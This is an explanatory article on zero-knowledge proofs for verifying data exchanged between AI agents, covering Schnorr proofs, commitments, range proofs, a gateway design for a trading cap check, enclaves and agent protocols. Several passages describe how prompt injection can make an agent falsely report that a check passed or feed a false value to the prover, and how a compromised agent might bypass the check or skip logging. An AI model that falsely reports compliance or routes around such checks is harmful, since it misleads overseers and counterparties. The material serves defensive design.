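# Zero-knowledge proofs for checking data passed between AI agents

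## Zero-knowledge proofs and the questions an agent asks about data

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, introduced the idea in 1985. Cryptocurrencies have since used it at scale to hide the details of payments, and researchers are now adapting it to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to fetch data, call tools and pass results to one another. For agents, the statement to be proved is usually about data that one agent holds and another has to rely on.

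Suppose an agent needs to know whether a figure held by a second agent complies with a rule. According to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026), the second agent currently either sends the figure or writes a sentence such as "I checked, the value is within policy".

The sentence is poor evidence because a language model wrote it. An attacker can get the model to write it when it is false by planting instructions in a document the model reads (a prompt injection). Even without an attacker, two runs of the same model can give different answers, and nobody can calculate in advance how often the answer will be wrong. The sentence also doesn't specify a policy version or a particular request, which makes it hard to hold the sender accountable later.

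Sending the figure lets the receiving agent make the comparison itself. But the figure then stays in that agent's prompt, and often in the logs of the software between the two agents and in a shared memory store that later sessions can read. An attacker can steal private data through an agent that holds it, reads untrusted text and can send messages out, and every agent that receives the figure may meet those conditions. Even with the figure, the receiver can confirm only that 48,000 is more than 40,000, and has to trust the sender about where the 48,000 came from.

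### Four questions behind the word "verified"

Take a lender's agent that asks an applicant's agent whether the applicant earns at least 40,000 euros a year. If the reply is "verified", it could be an answer to any of four questions:

- Condition: does the value, whatever it is, satisfy the rule, here that it is at least 40,000?
- Source: did the value come from the named source, say the employer's payroll system?
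- Computation: if a program or a model estimated the income from bank transactions, did the named program or model produce this estimate?
- Truth: does the applicant in fact earn that much?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. An applicant's agent can invent an income of 48,000 and then give a valid proof that it exceeds 40,000. Gopalakrishna regards this gap between the value in the proof and the value in the system of record as the binding limitation of such proofs, more than their cost. A figure can come from the payroll server and still be wrong because a clerk mistyped it. A program can run exactly as agreed but on the wrong month's transactions.

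The gap between computation and truth matters most when a language model produced the answer. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) makes this gap its main objection to using proofs in interactive agents, because a model can provably run correctly and still give a wrong answer. The objection is sound, but it isn't specific to cryptography, since repeating the whole computation would leave the same doubt. It also matters little when the receiving agent only needs to know whether a number is under a limit. No proof system directly resolves the question of truth. The receiving agent can only decide whose records, or which program's output, to treat as true, and then demand evidence on the other three questions.

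### What a proof has to guarantee

The *prover* makes the proof and the *verifier* checks it. The *statement* is the public claim, and the *witness* is the secret data that makes the claim true. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) describe the statement as what the verifier may know and the witness as what the prover must know and should not disclose. For the lender, the statement could be "the sealed value C is at least 40,000", and the witness would be the income together with whatever opens the seal.

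An ordinary proof often reveals more than it needs to. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, give the example of proving that a graph, a network of points and links, has a tour through every point. Showing the tour proves that one exists, but it reveals the tour itself as well as that one bit of information.

*Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) sets out the standard definitions. The statement is x, the witness is w, and R is the set of pairs (x, w) in which w makes x true. A program must be able to check quickly whether a pair is in R. A proof system must satisfy three conditions.

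*Completeness*: if (x, w) is in R and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts with overwhelming probability.

*Soundness* means that if the statement is false, no prover, even one that breaks the protocol, can make the verifier accept except with negligible probability. A negligible probability shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter (roughly, the key length) grows.

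A proof is *zero-knowledge* if, for every efficient verifier, there is an efficient program, called the *simulator*, that receives the statement without the witness and produces conversations that no efficient test can tell from real ones. Since the verifier could have generated such a conversation alone, it learns nothing from taking part except that the statement is true.

The soundness condition allows for error, which a mathematical proof does not. In the 1985 paper's method, the recipient of the proof must ask questions and has a very small chance of being wrongly convinced. In return, the method is very general. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements with a short witness that a computer can check quickly. This covers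 most of what one agent might want to show another about its data, provided somebody can state the claim exactly.

### The Schnorr proof in small numbers

The simplest working example is a protocol by Claus Schnorr for proving knowledge of a secret exponent. Gopalakrishna works through it with numbers small enough to check by hand.

All arithmetic uses remainders after division by p = 23. The powers of g = 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1. They repeat after these eleven values, so exponents count modulo 11. The prover's secret is x = 7, and the public value is y = 2^7 = 13. The statement is "the prover knows an exponent x for which 2^x = 13".

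| Step | Rule | In numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prover picks a random nonce w and sends a | a = g^w mod 23 | w = 3, so a = 8 |
| Verifier sends a random challenge e | any of 0 to 10 | e = 5 |
| Prover sends a response z | z = w + e·x mod 11 | 3 + 35 = 38, so z = 5 |
| Verifier checks an equation | g^z = a·y^e mod 23 | 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9; 8 × 13^5 leaves 8 × 4 = 32, which also leaves 9 |

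The two sides are equal because g^(w+ex) is g^w multiplied by (g^x)^e. The value z is the sum of e·x and the nonce, a random number the verifier never sees, so z alone could be any value from 0 to 10 and does not reveal the secret.

A cheat who does not know x can guess that the challenge will be 5, pick a response, say z = 6, and work backwards to the first message that makes the equation hold: a = g^z / y^5 = 18/4 = 16 modulo 23. The cheat sends 16. If the challenge is 5, the response 6 passes, since 2^6 and 16 × 4 both equal 18 modulo 23. If the challenge is any of the other ten values, the response fails, so the trick works one time in eleven.

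A prover can prepare for two different challenges on the same first message only if it already knows the secret. Suppose the honest prover, having sent a = 8, had received the challenge 8 instead of 5. The response would have been 3 + 56 = 59, which is 4 modulo 11. Anyone holding both responses, 5 and 4, can subtract one equation from the other and get x = (5 − 4)/(5 − 8) = 7 modulo 11. In *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations*, a draft specification for the Internet Research Task Force, Orrù and Yun (2026) call this property special soundness: two accepted answers to different challenges on the same first message yield the witness, which here is the secret x.

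If an honest prover's random number generator fails and it uses one nonce for two proofs, anyone who sees both can compute its secret by the same subtraction.

The example above is insecure because a cheat succeeds one time in eleven, and anyone can list the eleven powers and see that 13 is the seventh. Parameters used in practice are large enough to fix both problems. Hao (2017), in *Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof*, gives typical sizes of 2,048 to 3,072 bits for p and 224 to 256 bits for the number of powers. At those sizes, no practical method is known for recovering x from y on an ordinary computer. With a challenge of t bits, the cheat succeeds with probability 2^(−t). Orrù and Yun draw the challenge from a set large enough to keep the chance of guessing it below 2^(−250). A large quantum computer could compute x from y, and Orrù and Yun advise against these statements wherever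 such an adversary is a concern.

The cheat's trick also provides the simulator that the definition of zero-knowledge requires. The simulator chooses e and z at random and computes a from them, producing a conversation (16, 5, 6 in the example) that passes the check without using the secret. These fabricated conversations have exactly the same distribution as honest ones. The only thing a fabricator cannot reproduce is the order of events, because in a live run the prover sends a before the challenge exists.

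Two limits follow from this. The argument assumes an honest verifier, which picks its challenge at random rather than computing it from a in a way designed to extract information. Also, a recording of the conversation convinces nobody else, since the verifier could have made it up. An agent that wants to forward the proof to a third agent, or file it for an auditor, needs more than the recording.

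### Replacing the verifier's challenge with a hash

The *Fiat-Shamir transform*, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, removes the need for back-and-forth messages between prover and verifier. The prover computes the challenge itself by applying a cryptographic hash function, a public function with random-looking output that nobody knows how to control, to the first message and the statement. In the Schnorr proof, e = H(g, a, y, context). The prover then computes z as before and sends a and z in a single message. Any verifier can later recompute e and check the same equation.

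The hash now enforces the order of the messages. A prover must fix the first message, a, before learning the challenge, e, and changing a to suit e produces a new e. Hao describes the hash function as playing the part of an honest verifier, since it assigns an unpredictable challenge to every first message. This also prevents verifiers from choosing their challenges maliciously. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) states that if the interactive protocol is zero-knowledge against honest verifiers, the hashed version is zero-knowledge. The security arguments treat the hash as a perfectly random function, known as a random oracle. No real hash function is one, so the guarantee depends on an idealisation, though one that has long been used.

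A cheating prover gets only one attempt with a live verifier, but with a hash function it can try as many first messages as it likes and send only the one that works. With eleven possible challenges, this would take about eleven tries on average. The size of the challenge set therefore matters more than in the interactive version. With 2^250 possible challenges, the extra attempts do not help.

The hash must include y as well as a. Otherwise, the prover can fix a, e and z first and then solve the equation for a y that fits, which gives an accepted proof about a secret it never knew. Orrù and Yun give a related case with two equations, where the same omission lets a prover get a false statement accepted. Deployed verifiers have accepted forged proofs for similar reasons.

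The last input, the context, prevents replay. A copied proof is still valid, so an agent could answer today's request with last week's proof or another agent's. Gopalakrishna's system therefore hashes into the context a fresh number issued for the request, the version of the rule, a reference to the action awaiting approval and the identities of both agents. A proof copied from a different context then fails the check.

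### Commitments

The Schnorr proof concerns a secret key. To prove something about an income, the prover must first fix the number without revealing it. The prover can do this with a *commitment*, a short string that is tied to one value. The prover cannot change the value later, and someone who reads the string cannot learn the value from it.

The usual construction is the Pedersen commitment. It uses two public group elements, g and h, for which nobody knows the exponent that turns one into the other. The commitment to a value v with a random number r is C = g^v·h^r. (Over elliptic curves, this is written C = vG + rH.) In the small group, with g = 2 and h = 3, a commitment to v = 4 with r = 2 is 16 × 9 = 144, which reduces to 6. A commitment to v = 5 with r = 6 is also 6, and each of the eleven possible values has some r that gives 6. The commitment therefore carries no information about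 v, so cryptographers call it perfectly *hiding*.

However, a prover who could find the second pair could commit to 4 and later claim 5. Finding it requires the exponent that links h to g, which is 8 in this example and appears in the list of powers above. In a group of realistic size, computing that exponent is as hard as recovering a Schnorr secret, so the commitment is *binding* against any prover who cannot do that.

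Multiplying two commitments of this form gives a commitment to the sum of their values, and the verifier can do the multiplication without opening either one. Range proofs, which show that a committed number lies between two bounds, depend on this property.

### From a computation to a circuit

Schnorr's protocol and its relatives handle a few equations about exponents. A claim such as "this program, run on this data, printed this total" must first be translated into an arithmetic circuit. In *Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments for a von Neumann Architecture*, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2013) built a system that lets a client check the output of a program run by an untrusted server. It has two parts, which are still the usual ones. A circuit generator turns the program's execution into a circuit, and a proof system shows that the prover knows values that satisfy it.

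A *circuit* in this sense is a computation written as additions and multiplications, each of which becomes an equation. Take an invoice whose total t is the price p times the quantity q, plus a delivery fee f unless a flag b waives it. Three equations express the program:

- u = p·q
- b·(b − 1) = 0
- t = u + (1 − b)·f

The second equation forces b to be 0 or 1, and the third acts as an "if" statement. With p = 25, q = 20, f = 30 and b = 0, the intermediate value u is 500 and the total is 530. The witness consists of all the private values, including the intermediate ones. If any of them is wrong, at least one equation fails.

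As it stands, this circuit would prove almost nothing, because anybody can find a price and quantity that give 530. Orrù and Yun note more generally that a proof of knowing a witness conveys nothing when witnesses are easy to find. The designer has to add equations that tie p and q to something outside the prover's control, such as a commitment the prover made earlier or a record the supplier signed. Much of the difficulty in using these systems lies in making sure that the equations mean what the receiving agent thinks they mean, since the proof covers only the equations.

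Translation also adds computation. Circuits work on remainders modulo a large prime, where "less than" has no direct meaning, so a comparison that a processor makes in one step becomes a set of equations about individual bits. Language models are mostly multiplication and addition, so they can be translated in principle, but they contain billions of such steps, and proving that a given model produced a text takes correspondingly more computation. Some conditions cannot be translated at all. Gopalakrishna's example is whether a message is appropriate for a client, which takes judgement and has no arithmetic form.

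### What a SNARK adds

A *SNARK* (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof, sent in a single message, that takes much less work to check than repeating the computation. According to Yao and colleagues, its length is typically constant or grows with a power of the logarithm of the witness's size. A proof that listed every intermediate value would be as long as the computation and would reveal it.

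Many SNARKs achieve this brevity by using polynomials. The prover encodes all the values in the circuit as a polynomial, so that the equations all hold exactly when two polynomial expressions are identical. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so the verifier only needs to compare the expressions at one random point. With a degree of about a million and about 2^254 possible points, the probability of a false match is roughly 2^(−234). The prover commits to the whole polynomial before learning the point, which stops it from changing its answer afterward. Many of these systems use Fiat-Shamir hashing to generate the point.

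In "SNARK", "argument" means that soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must have a witness, not merely that one exists. A SNARK may not be zero-knowledge, so people write "zk-SNARK" to specify one that is. The meaning of "succinct" also varies. The handbook for Halo 2, the proof system used by the privacy-oriented cryptocurrency Zcash, calls a proof succinct if it is short, regardless of how long it takes to check. An agent's developer who reads "SNARK" on a product page should look up whether the system is zero-knowledge and what "succinct" means there.

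Some of the most compact systems also need a *trusted setup*, a one-time step in which participants generate public parameters from secret random numbers. They must then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, describes the field's purpose as letting an untrusted prover guarantee that it performed a requested computation correctly. This is almost exactly the computation question. Proofs can address the other questions only to the extent that a designer can express them as equations.

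### Signatures, enclaves and agent protocols

A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a private key approved a particular message. Adding the message to the hash inputs turns a Schnorr proof of knowing x into a signature on that message under the public key y. A signature doesn't show that the message is true, so an applicant's agent can validly sign "income is at least 40,000" when the income is 12,000. A zero-knowledge proof does show that a statement is true, though it may not show who made the proof.

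One zero-knowledge proof can cover both a condition on the data and the data's source. If the employer signs the payroll record, the applicant's agent can prove that it holds a record with a valid signature under the employer's public key and an income field of at least 40,000, without sending the record or the figure. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández make a similar distinction for agents that act. Evidence of an agent's identity, evidence that a policy permits a particular request, and evidence of what the agent then did support different claims, and having one kind does not provide the next.

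Hardware offers another kind of evidence about computation. An *enclave* is an isolated area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. Its *attestation* is a signed report of which program runs there.

Agents exchange all this over common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic, standardises how an agent discovers and calls tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), now a Linux Foundation project, standardises how agents describe themselves and send one another messages and tasks. Both have ways to authenticate the other party. In August 2026 neither had a field for a proof about the data in a message, and Gopalakrishna had to define one before two agents could exchange a proof.

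## Proving that an order is under a limit without revealing its size

Gopalakrishna defined that field for the Proof Gateway, an open-source system in which agents inside one company send each other proofs about private numbers instead of the numbers themselves. In the worked example, a brokerage's trading agent has prepared a $7.35 million order for a retail client, and a risk agent must check that it does not exceed the client's $10 million limit. The risk agent needs only a yes or no, but it normally receives the amount as well.

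The need is stronger between companies. American Express' *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of a customer's agent negotiating with a vendor's agent. The vendor wants to know that the customer's agent is authorized to spend a certain sum, but the customer loses bargaining power if the vendor learns the exact budget.

### The path of one request

The system starts from a registry of conditions. Each entry has a name, a version, a type, an owner and parameters such as the cap and the unit, and the company's governance team signs it. The entry for this case requires the order's value in cents to be at most 1,000,000,000.

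The gateway, a small program that contains no language model, handles each check. When the risk agent asks about an order, the gateway issues the request context, which includes a fresh random number. The prover must hash this context into the proof. The random number is also called a nonce, but it is public and unrelated to the secret nonce inside a Schnorr proof.

The trading side then fetches the order's value from its source. The prover sidecar, a separate program that runs beside the data, commits to the value and makes the proof.

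The gateway reads the cap from the registry, not from the prover's message, and checks the proof against it. The gateway then writes the result to an audit log and sends the risk agent "allow" with a reference to the log entry. Neither the message nor the log contains the amount.

Each log entry includes the commitment, a hash of the proof, the condition and its version, the agents and the result. The entries form a chain, h_i = SHA256(h_(i−1) ‖ entry_i), where ‖ joins two strings, so a change to an old entry alters every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the hashes, so the chain exposes tampering only if somebody else has kept a recent hash. An auditor repeating a check also needs the proof itself, since the log holds only its hash.

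The risk agent trusts the gateway's answer here, but it could check the proof itself, since anyone with the governance team's public key can verify one. Gopalakrishna points out that a compromised agent could then verify a proof and act on it without logging it, and suggests that verifiers send signed receipts to a shared log.

### The arithmetic of the cap

The sidecar commits to v = 735,000,000 with a random r:

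C = vG + rH

This is a Pedersen commitment, with G and H as its two public points. The verifier can't read v from C, but it can calculate with C. It takes the public cap and computes

D = 1,000,000,000·G − C = (1,000,000,000 − v)·G − rH

which is a commitment to the difference between the cap and the order, here 265,000,000. The verifier obtains D without learning either the order or the difference. Since it makes D itself, the prover has no chance to substitute a more convenient number.

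The prover must also show that the difference isn't negative. The multiples of G repeat after q steps, where q is about 7 × 10^75 for the curve in the faster version of the system, so −1 and q − 1 count as the same number and "negative" has no meaning. The prover instead shows that both v and the difference are at least 0 and less than 2^32, or 4,294,967,296. These numbers are too small relative to q to wrap around, so ordinary arithmetic applies.

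| | Order of $7.35 million | Order of $12.5 million | "Order" of −$1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v, in cents | 735,000,000 | 1,250,000,000 | −100,000,000 |
| Is v in the range? | yes | yes | no |
| Cap minus v | 265,000,000 | −250,000,000 | 1,100,000,000 |
| Is the difference in the range? | yes | no | yes |

For the $12.5 million order, the difference is −250,000,000, which the system treats as q − 250,000,000. That number takes about 252 binary digits to write, but the proof allows only 32. The prover has to cover v as well, because a proof about the difference alone would allow the negative order, and later software might handle a negative amount in unexpected ways.

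A prover could cheat only by breaking the commitment's binding property and opening C to a smaller v. A large quantum computer could do that and forge proofs from then on, but it still couldn't recover old order amounts, because the commitments are perfectly hiding.

### How a range proof works

A number lies between 0 and 2^32 − 1 exactly when it can be written with 32 binary digits. The simpler of Gopalakrishna's two proof engines uses this fact directly. It commits to each digit separately, C_i = b_i·G + r_i·H, and proves that each b_i is 0 or 1. The verifier multiplies each commitment by its digit's place value (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and adds the results to get the commitment to the full number.

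The prover can show that a digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. C_i is a plain multiple of H if the digit is 0, and C_i − G is one if the digit is 1. The prover knows the multiple, r_i, only for the true case, so it runs two Schnorr proofs side by side, an honest one for that case and a fabricated one for the other. It fabricates the proof by choosing its challenge in advance, as the cheat did in the small example earlier. The two challenges must add up to the output of the hash function, so the prover can choose only one of them freely, and the verifier can't tell which one it chose.

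Without these digit proofs, a prover could use any number as a "digit" and make the sum match a value far outside the range.

The code for the digit-by-digit proof is easy to audit, at about 300 lines of Python, but the proof itself is long. The other engine uses Bulletproofs, a system from 2018 that also needs no trusted setup. It combines all the digit conditions into one equation about two lists of numbers, then repeatedly folds the lists to half their length. Each folding adds two 32-byte values to the nine that every proof contains. A 32-digit number takes five foldings, so the proof has 19 values, or 608 bytes.

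### Size and speed

Gopalakrishna ran both engines on one virtual CPU, a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon, and recorded median times from a single logged run.

| What the prover shows | Method | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 32-bit range | digit by digit | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |
| One 32-bit range | Bulletproofs | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| One 64-bit range | Bulletproofs | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms |
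| Sixteen 64-bit ranges | one combined Bulletproof | 928 bytes | 173 ms | 13.7 ms |

The figures of 608 bytes, 6.2 ms to make and 1.0 ms to check are for one range, but the cap check needs two. Two separate proofs would double all three figures. One combined proof of two 32-bit ranges covers 64 bits in total, so it should take about as long as the single 64-bit proof, roughly 12 ms to make and 2 ms to check. This is still fast enough for an agent's tool calls, for which Gopalakrishna assumes a budget of 10 to 50 ms.

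A single combined proof for sixteen ranges replaces separate proofs totaling 10,752 bytes and halves the checking time. It would suit a chain of agents that passes several facts across one boundary, although the audit log would then have only one entry for the whole batch. Generating the proof takes 173 ms, which is too slow during a tool call but acceptable in a background task.

Proving a comparison of two numbers takes far less time than American Express's estimate suggests. The company puts proof generation at seconds to minutes, depending on the circuit, and recommends proofs mainly for work that can wait. General-purpose circuits require more computation. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built an authorisation check of only 531 constraints with Groth16, a SNARK that needs a trusted setup, and measured 352 ms to prove and 309 ms to verify. Both figures include the time to start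 the software, so the cryptography itself takes less time. The Proof Gateway is quick because it proves so little, and Gopalakrishna excludes proofs of a language model's own output because they require far too much computation for agent loops.

### Replays, forgeries and the eleven experiments

Hashing the gateway's random number into the proof doesn't prevent replay by itself, because an old proof still verifies with its old number. The gateway must also record the numbers it has accepted and reject any request that reuses one. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also have the gateway reject requests outside a time window, even if their numbers are unused. They treat the gateway's record as a separate assumption, because no property of the proof can prevent replay without this record. If an attacker takes over the gateway, replay protection is lost, but a proof still can't be transferred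 to another agent or request.

Gopalakrishna's eleven adversarial experiments try these and other attacks:

- An honest proof passes, as a baseline.
- The honest software refuses to make a proof for the $12.5 million order.
- The gateway rejects a proof with one flipped bit, and one with two digit commitments swapped.
- It rejects a valid proof presented with a different random number or a different version of the condition.
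- The registry refuses a condition without a signature, and one that somebody other than the governance team has signed.
- An edit to an old log entry breaks the hash chain.
- A malicious prover that uses 2 as a binary digit fails, as do 2,000 random attempts to forge a digit proof.

These tests show that the software works as designed. They are weak evidence of soundness, since 2,000 random guesses would almost certainly fail even against a seriously flawed system, and a real attacker would look for the flaw. Gopalakrishna calls the forgery test a sanity check and relies on the published security arguments for the underlying constructions. The software's refusal to prove a false statement is also weak evidence, because an attacker wouldn't use that software.

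Another set of tests sent complete requests between a trading agent and an execution venue. The venue accepted a compliant order and refused orders that had no proof, had a damaged proof, exceeded the cap, or came with another order's valid proof. The hash includes the order reference to prevent the last case, since a large order could otherwise use a small order's proof.

Even so, the order that the agent submits may differ from the one in the proof. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández regard this as a structural gap, since a proof about a request can't control what software does afterwards. Circumstances can also change between the check and the trade, for example if the client's limit falls. Part of the gap looks easy to close in the brokerage case. The venue has to learn the order's size to trade, so the agent could give it v and r, and the venue could recompute C and compare it with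 the commitment in the log.

Agents must also be unable to bypass the check. If an agent can reach the venue through a channel that doesn't require a proof, it can send an order over the limit. Gopalakrishna requires the software between the agent and the venue to refuse any governed action that arrives without a proof.

### Who may write the conditions

If the trading agent could register its own conditions, an attacker who controlled it wouldn't need to break any cryptography. The attacker could register a cap of 2^31 cents, about $21.5 million, and then truthfully prove that the $12.5 million order was below it. To prevent this, the governance team signs every entry, and the gateway rechecks the signature whenever it reads an entry.

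In *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, the party that relies on the answer also chooses the condition. This verifier, for example a lending protocol, registers a policy such as a minimum audit score, and agents prove that they satisfy it. The verifier has no reason to loosen its own policy, but if it can repeatedly test the same secret number against different thresholds, it can work the number out.

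Suppose the risk agent could choose the cap. It asks whether the order is at most $5 million and gets no proof, so it learns that the order is larger. It asks about $7.5 million and gets a proof. It then gets no proof for $6.25 million, $6.875 million, $7.1875 million or $7.34375 million, but gets one for $7.421875 million. After these seven questions, it knows the order to within about $78,000. Each question halves the number of possible amounts, which starts at about a billion, so 30 questions identify the order to the cent, since 2^30 is a little over a billion. At the speeds above, the proofs for all 30 would take less than half a second.

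Each of these proofs is perfectly zero-knowledge, but the responses to thirty well-chosen statements together reveal the order's size. A refusal is as informative as a proof, so hiding the proofs wouldn't help. The defence has to come from the registry, where the governance team can limit how many caps exist and who may ask about them. One fixed cap gives the risk agent one bit about an order. Revising a cap also needs care, because checking an order under both the old and new caps gives two answers.

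The gateway and anyone watching the network can also see which condition an agent invoked and when, so a burst of cap checks suggests a burst of trading. Gopalakrishna mentions padding and batching as remedies but did not test them.

A signed condition can still be wrong. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández note that a valid proof can accompany a wrong decision if the encoded rule differs from the policy the organisation intended. For example, if someone entered a cap in dollars where the system expects cents, the cap would be off by a factor of a hundred, and every proof would still verify.

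### The committed value and the value in the database

The range proof doesn't show that the committed number matches the one in the company's records. An agent with an order for $12.5 million can commit to 735,000,000 and give a valid proof that this is below the cap, just as the loan applicant's agent could with an invented income. A better range proof wouldn't help, because the proof doesn't use the order database.

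A prompt injection that makes a language model falsely write "the order is within the limit" could also make it pass a false amount to the proving software. With the proof, the receiving agent no longer has to trust the sending agent's arithmetic or its account of the check, but it still has to trust whatever supplied the number.

Gopalakrishna describes two arrangements that narrow the gap. In the preferred one, the sidecar runs next to the order database and reads the value directly. The trading agent never handles it, so an attacker who controls the agent's language model cannot replace the value. The database also signs the commitment so that the gateway can confirm where it came from.

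In the other arrangement, the database sends the agent the value, along with a signature on the value and the random number that open the commitment. This gives less privacy, because the agent sees the amount, but the database doesn't need proving software. When the source is an outside website that won't sign anything, web proofs can show where a value came from.

Both arrangements move the trust to the database and the people who run it. Neither gives a remote verifier a way to tell which program produced the commitment, so an operator could claim to run the approved sidecar while running something else.

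### Binding the proof to an enclave

An enclave's attestation is meant to identify the program running inside by reporting a measurement of it, in effect a fingerprint. Sending an attestation alongside a proof isn't enough, because an attacker could pair a genuine attestation from one run with a proof made elsewhere.

Gopalakrishna's construction ties each to the other. The program in the enclave first commits to the value. It then requests an attestation and places in it the hash

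SHA-384(C ‖ condition ‖ version ‖ nonce ‖ order reference)

so the attestation fits only this commitment and this request. The program next puts a hash of the attestation into the calculation of the proof's challenge, so the proof verifies only with this attestation. Both steps use the random number that the gateway issued for the request. With two separate numbers, an attacker might combine a fresh attestation with an old proof that had not yet expired.

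The governance team also signs the expected measurement and stores it in the registry like any other condition, so the registry specifies both the cap and the program that may be used to make claims about it. To accept a request, the gateway validates the attestation's signature, compares the measurement with the registered one, checks the random number, recomputes the hash above, verifies the proof, and records a hash of the attestation in the log.

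So far this has run only against a mock authority. A program signs the attestations in place of the processor, using a key that anyone can derive from public information, so an attacker could produce a valid attestation for any program. The tests show that the message formats and checks work together and that the gateway rejects a request when any step fails, but they provide no evidence of security against a real attacker.

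In an early version, the sidecar always included an attestation in the proof's hash, but the gateway expected one only if the registry held a measurement, so every proof failed when no measurement was registered. The unit tests missed the fault, but a run of the whole system exposed it. A company that adopts the scheme gradually could easily run into the same problem, because a proof bound to an attestation can't be checked without it.

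Real hardware would add overhead that nobody has yet measured for this design. The attestation would be several kilobytes long, which is several times the size of the proof, and the gateway would have to validate a chain of certificates. Every rebuild of the sidecar would change its measurement, so the governance team would have to sign the new measurement each time.

The enclave also needs a secure way to read data. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, one of the intended platforms, have no network connection of their own and communicate only through the host machine, which might be hostile. Gopalakrishna specifies, but has not implemented, an encrypted connection from the database into the enclave's memory, so that the host can delay or block the data but not read or change it. The details that identify the genuine database must be part of the measured program, or the host could redirect the connection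 to a fake database.

An enclave trusted to read the order could also compare it with the cap and sign the answer, which is the argument for using enclaves instead of proofs. Using both limits what someone can do by breaking the enclave. They can feed in a false amount, but they still can't prove a false statement about the amount they committed to.

### A place for proofs in MCP and A2A

Gopalakrishna's proof-carrying format, zk-attach/v0, contains the condition and its version, the name of the proof engine, the request context, the commitment, the proof, and an optional attestation. In MCP, it is sent with the parameters of a tool call, and the sensitive argument is omitted or replaced with a reference. In A2A, it is one part of a message. The prototype uses the same gateway and log for both protocols, so the check is the same for both.

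The format is one author's proposal, and other software won't recognise it. American Express found no broadly adopted standard for such proofs between agents, and said that a proof from one toolkit may not verify in another.

Any standard will also have to deal with how messages are encoded. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) explains that when an intermediate agent reads a message in JSON, the text format that MCP uses, and writes it out again, it may change the order of the fields. The meaning stays the same, but the hash changes, and a proof bound to the old hash fails. The paper recommends CBOR, a binary format that can give each message exactly one encoding, inside a signed envelope.

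Budzyn and colleagues also propose proofs for delegated tasks. An agent would prove that the content it passes on fits a policy in its credentials, without revealing the content. They state that a made-up or malicious result still gets a valid proof if it fits the policy. A cap check has the same weakness, because an order for the wrong shares passes as long as it is small enough.

### Hiding messages from an auditor

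A proof system for agents may also hide data from someone other than the receiving agent. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) presents zk-MCP, in which two agents exchange complete messages over ordinary MCP, but an outside auditor cannot read them. In the brokerage case, the risk agent would see the $7.35 million, which would be hidden only from the auditor.

After a session ends, an agent makes a SNARK about the messages it sent and received. The circuit checks that each message has the required format, matches it to one of eight known types, and counts the messages of each type. The auditor receives the counts and a hash of every message. Jing and Qi also describe proofs of how many tokens an agent used for billing purposes, but the circuit they specify covers format, types and hashes. The circuit accepts messages of up to 64 bytes, which is very short for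 agents that exchange documents.

The reported overhead is below 4.14% for sessions of eight messages with three language models. It is low largely because the agents generate the proofs after they finish exchanging messages. The figure can't be compared with the Proof Gateway's millisecond timings, because a risk agent needs its answer before the order goes out. The system also needs a trusted setup.

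zk-MCP hashes each message without adding a random number, so an auditor who suspects what a message contains can hash the guess and compare. This makes its privacy weaker than Jing and Qi suggest when they argue that the auditor can't recover a message because the hash is one-way. If the only unknown in a message is an amount in cents up to $10 million, a computer can try all billion possibilities. The random r in the Pedersen commitment prevents this kind of guessing, and including a random number in each message's hash would fix zk-MCP in the same way.

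The source problem also applies here. The proof shows that the counts match the hashed messages, but an agent could leave out a message or invent one. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare both agents' hashes, which fails if the two agents collude.

### Zero-knowledge proofs in European law

Gopalakrishna presents the cap check partly as a way to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A retail client's order is personal data, and Article 5(1)(c) limits such data to what is necessary for its purpose. Article 25 requires organisations to implement that principle through technical measures. A risk agent that only has to check whether an order is within a limit arguably doesn't need the amount.

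The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) goes further and names the technique. It creates a digital identity wallet for storing official documents, and recital 14 says that member states "should integrate different privacy-preserving technologies, such as zero knowledge proof" so that a service can check a statement about a person without seeing the data behind it. Proving that an order is under a limit without revealing its size is the same kind of task as proving that someone is over 18 without giving a birth date.

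Neither the recital, the rest of the regulation nor the wallet's technical specification makes such proofs mandatory, and the regulation covers identity wallets, not messages between a company's agents (Podda, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025, *The impact of zero-knowledge proofs on data minimisation compliance*). Member states must provide the wallets by the end of 2026, according to EUR-Lex's *The establishment of the European digital identity framework*.

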